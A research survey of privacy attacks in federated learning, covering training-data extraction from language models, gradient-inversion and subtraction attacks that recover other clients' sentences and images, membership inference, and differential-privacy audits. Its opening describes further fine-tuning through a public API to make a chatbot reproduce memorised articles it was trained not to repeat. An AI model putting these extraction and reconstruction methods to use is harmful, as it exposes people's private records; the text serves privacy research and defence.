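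A model can retain training text that ordinary prompts fail to extract. Chatbots rarely repeat training data in response to standard extraction prompts because their developers have trained them to behave differently. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how further training through ChatGPT's public API made the model output pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorised earlier. Anyone who downloads a federated model can likewise train their copy further before trying to extract text from it.

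### Memorisation in federated fine-tuning

Institutions that train a language model together usually start from an existing one and fine-tune it on their own documents. Several studies since 2025 have measured what such models memorise, often assuming that the attacker is one of the clients.

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues fine-tuned models for three clients on medical questions and answers. They mixed in 1,304 real medical records and repeated 30% of them ten times. After five rounds, they gave the model between 10 and 500 tokens from a record and checked whether it continued with the record's next 50 tokens.

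Before fine-tuning, the models completed fewer than 0.06% of the test passages word for word. Fine-tuning all the parameters led to what Bossy and colleagues call "alarmingly high rates of memorization". LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, reduced memorisation up to tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

The amount of memorisation with LoRA depends on its rank, which determines how many parameters it trains. In a test on pooled data, a model with 3 billion parameters gave these results:

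| LoRA rank | Passages reproduced, records seen once per pass | Passages reproduced, records repeated ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 50% | 53.0% |

At rank 4, repetition made no real difference, but at higher ranks the model reproduced repeated records far more often than other records. This matters for hospitals, where staff often copy text from one note into the next. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA highly resistant to extraction, even under a looser definition of memorisation. Bossy and colleagues suspect that near-zero results for LoRA come from using small models such as GPT-2. Their own test requires the attacker to already have the start of the record, up to 500 tokens.

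Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, studied an attacker who has none of the victim's text. Five clients used LoRA to fine-tune models on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds. The attacking client took phrases that came just before personal details in its own documents and had the global model complete each one 15 times. With this and related methods, it recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that occurred in another client's documents but not in its own. Names, addresses and birthdays were the easiest to recover.

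That figure probably overstates how much the model had memorised. A detail counted as recovered if any output began with it, whatever the prompt, and the attacker didn't know which client the detail came from. With so many attempts, a model that wasn't trained on the victim's documents would also produce some common names and plausible birthdays. The documents were also public, so the original models may have been trained on some of them before fine-tuning.

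A stricter measure gave much lower figures. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for three clients. They prompted it with the beginnings of one client's texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with the other clients' texts. The detector found a match for 0.05% of prompts in summarisation, 0.8% in question answering and 1.4% in dialogue. It found none in classification, where the answers were too short for it to detect anything.

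These matches include paraphrases and similar ideas, so some may reflect similarities between the clients' texts. In the dialogue task, prompts produced matches with other clients' texts almost as often as with the same client's (1.4% against 1.5%). Longer prompts usually produced fewer matches, whereas in Bossy and colleagues' experiments they made word-for-word memorisation more likely.

Evidence on whether federated training itself reduces memorisation is mixed. Bossy and colleagues generally found less memorisation with federated training than with pooled data, though Llama 2 7B memorised slightly more. Udsa and colleagues found no clear difference. They suggest that earlier studies found a benefit because those studies tested unusual phrases planted in the data, not the clients' ordinary text.

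### Reconstructing the one unknown record

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave the attacker the model's parameters, the training algorithm and every training record except one. They call this attacker unrealistic, but differential privacy is designed to protect against someone with the same knowledge.

Simple models can be attacked with arithmetic alone. For example, if a model is the average of its training values, someone who knows all but one of them can find the last by subtraction, as with a securely computed sum.

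Logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, is vulnerable in a similar way. When training has reached the best possible parameters w, the gradients of all records add up to zero, so the unknown record z satisfies

∇ℓ(w; z) = −Σ ∇ℓ(w; known records)

The attacker can calculate the right-hand side. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by each of its features. The model normally includes a constant feature equal to 1, so one entry of the gradient is the error itself. Dividing the other entries by the error gives the record's features exactly, and the attacker can then use the features and the error to work out the label. The attack works just as well if the model doesn't overfit.

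Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the reconstruction. The attacker trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known data plus a different image of the attacker's own. The second network learns to predict the added image from a shadow model's parameters. The attacker then gives it the real model's parameters, and it outputs an estimate of the unknown image.

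Balle and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 unknown images per dataset. They counted the attack as successful if the average reconstruction was closer to the unknown image than the most similar image the attacker already had.

| Dataset | Error of the most similar known image | Error of the reconstruction | Error if the starting parameters are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0232 | 0.0089 | 0.0695 |
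| CIFAR-10 photos | 0.0291 | 0.0049 | 0.0931 |

The attack also worked when the attacker saw only the models' outputs, and it worked against a CIFAR-10 model trained on 50,000 known images. It failed when the attacker didn't know the initial parameters. Relying on their secrecy gives weak protection in federated learning, because fine-tuning often starts from a public model and clients in the first round receive the initial parameters.

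Later attacks are designed to recover whole training sets. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) finds that recovery becomes possible when the number of parameters reaches roughly the number of training examples times the number of values in each. For 100 colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 307,000 parameters. In the experiments on neural networks, the count includes only the last layer's parameters, and the attacker needs to know their starting values. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also uses the change in parameters over the course of training, and assumes that all training examples have been scaled to vectors of the same length.

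*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) identifies a limit to such attacks. Under certain conditions, merging two training examples into one, or splitting one into two, doesn't change how well the dataset explains the model. Infinitely many datasets then fit the same model, including some that are nothing like the real one. An attacker who doesn't already know roughly what the data looks like can't tell which is correct. This doesn't rule out Balle and colleagues' attack, because their attacker knows almost the entire dataset.

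### Two studies of gene activity

Two biomedical projects from 2026 rely on secure aggregation without added noise and test what their results reveal. Both summarise gene activity measurements as a small number of patterns, each describing genes that tend to vary together. A person whose data helped determine the patterns usually fits them slightly better than an outsider does, and the attacks exploit this difference.

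*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) analyzes blood cells from 261 people, 162 of them with lupus. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.906 when the attacker saw each hospital's patterns separately, and 0.609 when the attacker saw only the combined patterns, which is what secure aggregation would reveal. Most of the drop seems to come from combining more people, since attacks on a single site's patterns had an AUC of 0.98 with 20 people but only 0.61 with 130.

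An AUC of 0.609 is still above chance, and Faes and colleagues say it isn't a worst-case limit. They also simulated secure aggregation instead of running a protocol, so a real system might reveal more to the server than the combined patterns.

They could also predict a person's ancestry (AUC 0.81) and sex (AUC 0.65) from how strongly that person showed the released patterns. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this. However, the attacker needs the person's gene-activity data, and the same method would probably work on people outside the study. The prediction may therefore be closer to the smoking study's effect on Mary than to a leak of participants' data.

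In *FPLIER*, Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which an exact result appears safe. They simulated groups of three or four institutions and added varying amounts of public data to the private samples. The ratio of samples to genes, n/p, mattered most.

Two samples with three genes each are two points in three-dimensional space, and together with the origin they define a plane. Both samples lie exactly on that plane, but an outsider's sample almost certainly doesn't. Three independent samples span the whole space, so any outsider's sample also fits perfectly and the test no longer distinguishes members from outsiders.

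During training, the server can work out this plane from the securely computed sum it receives. With 6,574 genes and 937 private samples, the ratio of samples to genes (n/p) was 0.14 and the attack was almost perfect. Once public data brought n/p above 1, the attack's AUC fell quickly to about 0.5. With 18,113 genes, adding all the available public data raised n/p only to 0.56, and the attack always worked. Restricting the analysis to the 2,000 most variable genes solved this problem.

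Attacks on the released model were less successful to begin with, but their success declined more gradually as n/p increased. For two of the four institutions in one simulation, the attack AUC hardly fell. The pattern persisted when the researchers divided the data differently, so it probably wasn't due to chance. Some institutions' patients can therefore remain exposed even when the overall n/p looks safe.

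A high n/p also doesn't protect against an attacker who knows every person's gene measurements but one. The server receives the sum Σ y yᵀ, where each y is one person's list of measurements. The attacker can subtract the known terms, which leaves a single y yᵀ. Its diagonal contains the squares of the remaining person's measurements, and the other entries show which measurements have the same sign. Together, these determine the whole list, except that all the signs could be flipped. Malpetti and colleagues describe their protection as empirical rather than formal.

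### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, because another attack may succeed. On the CIFAR-10 models, the loss threshold identified 0.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while LiRA identified 8.4% at the same FPR.

A failed attack also shows less when the test is small. One of the two exposed institutions in Malpetti and colleagues' study had about 40 samples that weren't used for training. Wrongly identifying just one of them as training data gives a false positive rate of 2.5%, so the test can't measure how well an attack performs at a rate of 0.1%. An average over all records also can't rule out that a few of them are badly exposed.

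A failed attack is more informative if it had more advantages than a real attacker would have. Hayes and colleagues gave their attack thousands of models and exact knowledge of the training method. Its modest results are a good reason to expect attacks of the same kind with fewer resources to do no better against similar models. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, or about an attacker who also has earlier versions of the model.

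Tests before release are still useful for finding problems. In Malpetti and colleagues' system, each institution can attack the model with its own data and ask the others not to release it if the attack works too well. A successful attack also gives a lower bound on ε. If δ is ignored, a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% is possible only if ε is at least ln 84, or about 4.4. An attack that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any ε, including the infinite ε of a model trained without noise.

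## Experiments that attack successive versions of the global model

Someone who downloads the finished model sees the combined result of all the training rounds. A client that takes part in training also receives intermediate versions. The difference between two consecutive versions depends on only one cohort's data in one round, so an attacker can study the data in much smaller portions. In a project with 200 rounds, a hospital that joins every round gets 200 of these differences.

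### Subtracting one's own update

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, give a simple formula for what a client can work out from one such difference. Suppose c clients each send the gradient of their own data, and the server takes one step of size η against the average gradient, G. The new model is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηG

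A client with both models can calculate G as (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)/η. It also knows its own gradient, G_own, so it can find the average gradient of all the other clients:

R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

Multiplying G by c turns the average into a sum. Subtracting G_own leaves the sum of the other clients' gradients, and dividing by c − 1 gives their average. For example, if four clients have gradients of 2, 5, −1 and 6 for some parameter, the average is 3. The first client calculates (4 × 3 − 2)/3 = 3.33, which is the average of 5, −1 and 6.

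The client has to know the step size and the number of participants. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, the client needs the total number of training examples instead of c. With two clients, R is the other client's gradient, as in the earlier case of two hospitals. With more clients, R is a mixture of the other clients' gradients, which the attacker has to separate.

Secure aggregation doesn't change what this client sees, because clients never received each other's updates and the server still sends out the same new model, apart from small rounding errors.

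The attacker needs both versions of the model, so a phone that takes part only once isn't enough, and the attacker would also need one in the next cohort.

### What the others' average reveals

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues used the same subtraction in some of the earliest attacks by one participant on another. Most of their experiments had only two participants.

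The non-zero entries of a text model's update can reveal which words occur in the data, so an attacker can check whether these include every word of a known text. Melis and colleagues tried this on data from the location app Foursquare, with places instead of words. The attack never missed a member, but it wrongly identified some non-members. When a batch contained 100 people's location histories, 99% of the histories identified as members really were. With 2,000 people per batch, only 62% were, because a long list of places matches many people by chance.

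For property inference, the attacker calculates gradients from its own photos, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. It then applies the classifier to the other participant's gradients. When two participants trained a model to recognise gender, Melis and colleagues could identify perfectly which batches showed only people in sunglasses, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data. The model's early layers had learned to distinguish such features even though the task didn't require it. With a model that predicted the ratings in online reviews of doctors, the researchers could tell almost perfectly which kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about.

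The attacks weakened as more participants joined. On photos, the AUC was about 0.8 with 12 participants and lower with more. For some writers of online reviews, it stayed high even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. In tests of federated averaging with three and five participants, the attack detected photos of two particular people but failed for two others.

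These experiments favoured the attacker because the target was the only honest participant whose data had the property. If several hospitals treat the same disease, an attacker may learn from R that the disease is present but not at which hospitals. Timing can sometimes help identify the source. In one experiment, a third participant joined after 250 rounds with photos of a certain person, and the attacker's detection score rose almost immediately. An attacker who knew who had just joined could guess that the new participant had the photos.

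### Recovering whole sentences

Until recently, attacks that recovered exact text needed the gradient of a single client. The strongest of them, DAGER, stops working when the number of tokens in the batch approaches the model's hidden dimension, the number of values the model uses internally to represent each token. In a small language model this dimension may be 768, which limits the attack to about 48 sentences of 16 tokens each. A gradient averaged over several clients easily covers more tokens than that.

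Shrikanth and colleagues got past this limit by removing each sentence from R once they had recovered it. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client, and all the work happens on its own computer after a single round:

1. The attacker finds out which tokens the other clients' texts contain. As in the attack by Melis and colleagues, the non-zero entries reveal them. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
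2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, and keeps only the most promising beginnings. A good next token has to sound natural to the language model and also fit the gradient. The gradient of a token's output parameters contains the model's internal state just before each place where the token occurred. If the model's state after "the patient was" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for "discharged", that word probably came next in someone's text.
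3. It checks each candidate by calculating the gradient that the sentence would produce and comparing this with R, token by token. A real sentence should be present in R at the same scale for each of its tokens. Tokens that also occur in other sentences distort the comparison, so the attacker accepts a sentence if at least three tokens agree and one of them is near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences from R and starts again with the remainder. It stops when a pass finds nothing new.

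If R₀ is the original average and βₓ is the scale at which sentence x appears in it, the remainder after each pass is

R = R₀ − Σₓ βₓ ∇ℓ(x)

where the sum covers every sentence recovered so far.

The main test used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and four other clients that each had 32 sentences from movie reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes found another 49. None of the accepted sentences was wrong. Smaller tests with 64 sentences took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

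Shrikanth and colleagues also attacked a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion, using emails from the energy company Enron and medical articles as private data. The recovered emails included names, phone numbers and a street address. The attack exactly recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences from averages with four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any test. Counting only complete sentences puts one of them, DAGER, at a disadvantage, because it can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, even when it finds all the others.

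### How much text can hide a sentence

The attack fails when R contains too much text. These are the results for Pythia-160M with sentences of up to 16 tokens:

| Private data | Recovered from 128 sentences | Recovered from 512 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 100 (78%) | 42 (8%) |
| Enron emails | 123 (96%) | 48 (9%) |
| Medical articles | 117 (91%) | 76 (15%) |

The total number of sentences seems to matter more than the number of clients, so adding clients protects the others mainly by adding text. With 512 sentences of up to 8 tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 clients had 8 sentences each and 40.8% when 4 clients had 128 each.

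A cohort of 1,000 phones with 50 sentences each would have 50,000 sentences, about a hundred times as many as in the right-hand column. This attack would almost certainly recover nothing from such an average. Two or three hospitals that fine-tune a model on small batches are much closer to the successful tests, though a hospital that computes its update from thousands of notes is not. Larger models can also leak more text because they have a larger hidden dimension and wider layers, and one step of the attack works only if the number of different tokens doesn't exceed the width of the layer it uses.

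Most of the recovered texts were short. The attack recovered every text in a test with 32 Enron emails when Shrikanth and colleagues capped the length at 48 tokens or fewer. Only 80% of the sentences it accepted were correct with a cap of 64 tokens, and only 66.7% with a cap of 96. The paper's claim of 100% precision therefore holds only for shorter texts.

Some of the "private" text may also have been in the language models' training data. Pythia and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes Enron emails and medical papers. Familiar text is easier to guess, and the attack relies partly on guessing. It recovered 100 of the 128 movie-review sentences, but only 48 when it ignored how natural a sentence sounded. Without the evidence from the gradient it recovered none, so familiarity alone can't explain the result.

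### Assumptions about the training

Shrikanth and colleagues assume that the server takes a plain average of raw gradients. The attack recovered 101 of 128 sentences whether or not the server weighted clients by their amount of data. It recovered none when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average separately. In the first round, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. An attack designed for FedAdam might do better.

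Ordinary federated averaging involves several local steps, so the resulting update isn't exactly a gradient. Recovery was still the same in 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. This is surprising because the attacker compares R with gradients at the starting model, while each later step uses a model that has changed. The model probably changed very little in these settings. Long local training at a high learning rate could be much harder to attack.

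The full attack also needs a language model in which two parts of each layer run in parallel instead of one after the other. A reduced version works on the more common sequential design, but less well. Across all the tests on GPT-2, it accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and it found nothing among 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

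Finally, the clients have to fine-tune all of the model's parameters, because gradients contain less information with LoRA. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* that reconstruction is still possible with LoRA. They attacked image models and had the clients also train parameters that mark the position of each part of the image, which made the reconstructed images much clearer. But their attacker was a server that chose the model's design and saw each client's gradient separately. A fellow client who has only an average would find reconstruction much harder.

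Adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient stopped the attack completely at every level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Step 3 accepts only very close matches, so small errors defeat it, though another attack might tolerate them. The rounding in secure aggregation could also interfere with the attack if coarse enough, but Shrikanth and colleagues didn't test this. Clipping alone had no effect, and the attack still recovered 100 sentences, because the attacker can adjust the scale.

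### Recovering images by repeated subtraction

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses a similar cycle to recover images. The method applies to networks where every first-layer neuron receives the whole image. Each of these neurons activates for some images and not for others. If exactly one image in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient of the neuron's weights is that image multiplied by some number, and the gradient of its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) is that number.

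Suppose only one image activates a neuron. The image has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.2, and the neuron's bias gradient is 0.5. Its weight gradients are then 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing these by the bias gradient gives the exact pixels. The attacker then subtracts this image's contribution from every other neuron's gradients. This leaves only one image's contribution in some neurons that two images had activated, and the attacker can recover that image in the same way.

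Earlier attacks of this type stopped after the first set of images. By continuing past that point, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94–100% of the photos in ImageNet batches of up to 128, using only observations of honest training.

The experiments attacked the gradient of one client, but the mathematics should also work for an average. If eight clients start from the same model and each compute one gradient from 16 photos, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of a single batch of all 128. The attacker would then recover photos without knowing whose they were. The method doesn't directly apply to the many image models that begin by processing small patches of the image, and the exact relationship it relies on would not hold if clients took several local steps.

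### Combining many rounds

The attacks so far have each used the sum from one round at a time, but a sum that reveals little alone can reveal a lot when combined with others. Suppose that two of the three clients from the secure aggregation example take part in each round, and that each client's update stays the same from round to round. The sums are 11 for clients 1 and 2, 2 for clients 1 and 3, and 5 for clients 2 and 3. Each update is included in two of these sums, so the three updates add up to (11 + 2 + 5)/2 = 9. Subtracting each sum from 9 gives the update of the client who was absent from that round, which is 4 for client 1, 7 for client 2 and −2 for client 3.

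Secure aggregation works perfectly in each of these rounds, but the server knows who took part and can write one equation per round.

Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each client's average update. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) showed that such estimates can still be useful. They simulated 300 rounds with 50 clients, 10 of them chosen at random each round. Five clients had a certain image in their training data, and the server tried to identify those five from the summed updates.

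The server first uses its own images to train a detector, which computes a weighted sum of an update's entries. This score tends to be higher if the client trained on the target image. Because the score is a weighted sum, the score of the total equals the sum of the individual clients' scores. The server can therefore apply the detector to each round's total and solve for 50 average scores, instead of 50 complete updates with thousands of entries each. Errors in individual entries are then less likely to build up.

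Kerkouche and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the server finds most of the five clients and wrongly flags few others. The score peaked at 79% in one test and 86% in another. The method needed about 100 rounds, or twice the number of clients, to give stable answers. It was less accurate with more clients, or with more images per client, because the extra images diluted the target's effect. The server also needed the target image and, in these tests, 5,000 or 6,000 similar ones. The method is still closer to a practical attack than Ngo and colleagues' worst-case audit, in which the server chose two updates that were easy to tell apart.

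### Recovering who took part

The server doesn't always need a record of who took part in each round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the server knows only how often each client trained in every block of ten rounds. Companies collect this sort of statistic to check that training doesn't drain phone batteries.

A client's attendance over 200 rounds is a list of 200 zeros and ones. If each client's update stays the same, each parameter's sums across the rounds are a combination of these lists. The server searches for lists that fit the sums and match the known counts. Once it has them all, it can solve for the individual updates and attack each one as if there were no secure aggregation. In simulations with artificial updates, this worked for 1,024 clients when the server observed 2,048 rounds, but not when it observed only 1,024 rounds.

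In the main experiments by Lam and colleagues, the server sent out the same model in every round to keep the updates stable, so the model never improved. They also tested an honest-but-curious server that let training proceed normally, with 100 clients and 200 rounds. The table shows the share of attendance records that the server recovered when each client had 64 images and used batches of 8.

| Passes over the local data per round | Attendance records recovered |
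|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 or more | 0% |

These results were for a low learning rate of 0.001. At 0.01 the attack usually failed even with few passes, because the updates changed too much from one round to the next. Long local training therefore hinders this attack, but engineers choose it for speed, and it doesn't guarantee protection.

Attacks that solve equations across rounds need at least as many rounds as clients, so a phone project with a million devices and 10,000 rounds has far too few. The equations also don't help much if the same ten hospitals join every round, because every sum contains all ten updates and the attacker can't separate them. If one hospital misses a round, comparing the sums with and without it could give a rough estimate of its update. The most exposed projects probably have dozens or hundreds of clients and a different selection in each round.

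### Comparing released versions

People who take no part in training can also compare versions if a company releases an updated model. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the risk with averages. Suppose a company publishes an average age of 40 for 1,000 people, then adds ten people and publishes a new average of 40.1. Anyone can calculate that the ten newcomers have an average age of (1,010 × 40.1 − 1,000 × 40)/10 = 50.1. Each newcomer's age is now obscured by only nine others instead of 1,009.

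Jagielski and colleagues ran a membership inference attack such as LiRA on the old and new versions of a machine learning model and combined the two scores. The attacker could only query the models. On FMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, access to both versions raised the attack's accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 79%. The risk was greater when the new data differed sharply from the old.

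Training again on all the data leaked less than training only on the new data when the update was small, but more when it was large. These experiments used pooled data, and a federated model that thousands of phones have updated over many rounds may leak less. The experiments still show that testing one released version can underestimate what an attacker could learn from two.

### Servers that change the model

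A dishonest server controls the model that each client trains, so it can influence the updates before secure aggregation adds them up. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show that a server can expose one client's update in the sum by sending different models to different clients, however many others take part. This works even with a perfect protocol, because the security theorem covers only the summation, not how clients compute their updates. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, report reconstructing training data under secure aggregation by altering only the model's parameters. Clients can check that they all received the same model, but this check won't detect a server that sends everyone the same altered model.

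## Experiments that test what added noise prevents and what it costs

Differential privacy provably limits what any attacker could learn, but real attackers may learn far less. Experiments can measure how well attacks work at a given ε and how much the noise reduces accuracy.

### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025 NIST held an exercise in which teams attacked federated models trained on genetic data. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), the winner in two of its three categories, describes the results in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*.

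Four clients trained neural networks to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants per plant. They trained one set of models without differential privacy, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10. The unit of privacy was a single plant's record. The attacker was a malicious server that could query each client's own model. For each of 73 records, it had to work out which client, if any, had trained on it. One client colluded with the server and revealed which records it had used.

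De Carvalho Bertoli trained seven standard classifiers to recognise members from the models' predictions. Another classifier learned from the colluding client's records to combine those seven scores with the loss. The table also includes a test on the colluding client's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members, which uses a simplified version of LiRA that needs no shadow models as the comparison.

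| | No noise | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly, combined attack | 39 of 73 (53%) | 28 of 73 (38%) | 18 of 73 (25%) |
| Records assigned correctly, best other attack | 22 of 73 (30%) | 21 of 73 (29%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| Members found at an FPR of 1%, combined attack | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found at an FPR of 1%, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
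| Accuracy of the federated model | About 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10, no attack did meaningfully better than random assignment, which would get about 26% of the records right. At ε = 200, the combined attack's lead over its best competitor was small enough to be chance. But it found four of the 13 members with at most one false alarm, while the simplified LiRA found none, so testing with LiRA alone would have made the model seem safer than it was.

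The result at ε = 10 offers only limited reassurance. An attack that finds 20% of members on average would still find none of the 13 about one time in 18. The accuracies come from a separate simulation of 50 training rounds, where guessing among the four colours would be right 25% of the time. The models with ε = 10 learned little or nothing in that simulation, so they had little to reveal about their training data.

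Besides the added noise, the private models used a different optimiser and a different way of normalising values inside the network, and these changes may explain part of the drop in attack success. Training for 100 passes over very few records also made the models overfit, which helped the attacker.

The server could query each client's model separately, so the exercise tested noise but not secure aggregation. A server that received only the sum would probably have identified fewer records. Tracing a record to its client would also have been harder.

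### Audits from a single training run

Privacy audits, which use attacks to find a lower bound on ε, can reveal mistakes in a proof or the software. Early audits needed hundreds or thousands of training runs, some with a particular record and some without it.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to one run by testing many records at once:

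1. The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. The model trains once on the selected canaries and the ordinary data.
3. The auditor scores each canary, for example by its loss. It guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest scores weren't, and makes no guess about the rest.
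4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If δ is negligible, ε-differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is correct to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right, the 80% success rate corresponds to an ε of 1.39. After allowing for luck, Steinke and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound of about 1.16 with 95% confidence. Even 1,000 correct guesses would show only that ε is at least 5.8, so an audit of this size can't confirm a very large privacy loss.

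Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proved ε of at most 4 and measured a lower bound of 1.8. Their auditor saw the model after every training step. The true ε lies between 1.8 and 4, and the audit can't show whether the gap comes from a weak attack or a pessimistic proof.

Canaries can interfere with one another because they all train the same model. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to design canaries that are easy to detect without disturbing the model. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor divides the canaries into small groups, includes one from each, and guesses which one was included.

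A hospital that receives a finished model can't add canaries to its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) therefore proposes comparing records that were in the training data with records that weren't. It likens this to an observational study rather than a randomised trial. The method has to correct for other differences between the two groups, such as the age of the texts.

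### An audit for federated learning

In federated learning, an auditor may have no access to the clients' data and can't rerun the training on millions of phones. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) add canary clients instead of canary records. Each canary client picks a random direction and, whenever the server selects it, sends an update of the full clipping length in that direction.

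In a model with 4.1 million parameters, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The auditor calculates the cosine of the angle between each canary's update and the final model. A canary that took no part in training would have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,100,000, or about 0.0005. If the canaries that took part have noticeably higher cosines, the model retains traces of individual clients. The auditor fits a bell curve to their cosines and calculates ε from how much this curve differs from the one for absent canaries.

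Andrew and colleagues modeled an attacker who sees every round by comparing each canary with the change to the model in every round and keeping the highest cosine. They tested both attackers on a next-word predictor trained on Stack Overflow posts, with 341,000 clients, each taking part once, and 1,000 canaries.

| Proved ε | Estimated ε, attacker sees every round | Estimated ε, attacker sees only the final model | Lower bound on ε, final model only |
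|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45,800 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimates are not formal bounds. One of them, 382, exceeds the proved limit of 300, which can happen because the method extends the fitted curves far beyond the observed data. The last column gives a 95% lower bound from a more cautious calculation.

With little noise, an attacker who sees every round comes close to the proved limit on privacy loss, so the limit does not greatly overstate the risk from a fellow client who collects many versions of the model. The estimated loss is far smaller for an attacker who has only the final model, though a different attack might reveal more.

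The lower estimates also apply only if the intermediate models stay secret, which they don't when the server sends them to phones. Andrew and colleagues suggest keeping them inside trusted execution environments on the clients. The estimated ε rose sharply when canaries took part two, four or eight times, so these results probably understate the exposure of a hospital that joins every round.

### The accuracy that noise costs

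On the same Stack Overflow task, the model predicted 25.3% of words correctly without noise. Accuracy fell to 24.0% at a proved ε of 194, 23.1% at 94, 21.5% at 40 and 20.6% at 29. The model therefore lost almost a fifth of its correct predictions while ε was still well above 10. The cohort had only 167 clients, and a larger one would have diluted the noise more.

The number of contributors matters so much because of how the noise adds up. Suppose a model trains for T rounds on the entire dataset of N records, with clipping limit C and a total privacy loss of ρ in the zCDP scale. Each round uses 1/(2z²), so the noise multiplier z has to be √(T/2ρ), and the average contains this much noise:

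noise per parameter = C · √(T/2ρ) / N

In the earlier example with 100 rounds, z = 5 and an ε of 12.5, the noise vector for a model with a million parameters is 1,000 times as long as its typical entry. If N is 1,000, the vector's length is 5C. The useful part of the average can't be longer than C, so the noise is at least five times as long. If N is a million, the noise vector's length is 0.005C.

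This explains why small datasets such as the soybean clients' are hard to protect. More computing power can increase the number of records in each round, but once every round covers the whole dataset, only more data, fewer rounds or a higher privacy loss can reduce the noise.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how privacy, data and computing power interact. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and used the results to predict the loss under other conditions. They assumed that each person contributes one piece of text.

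Differential privacy limits how much extra computing power can improve a language model, whereas without it the gains continue as long as there is enough data. For 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues predict that extra computing power stops helping at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Improving the model much further would require data from more people or a higher ε.

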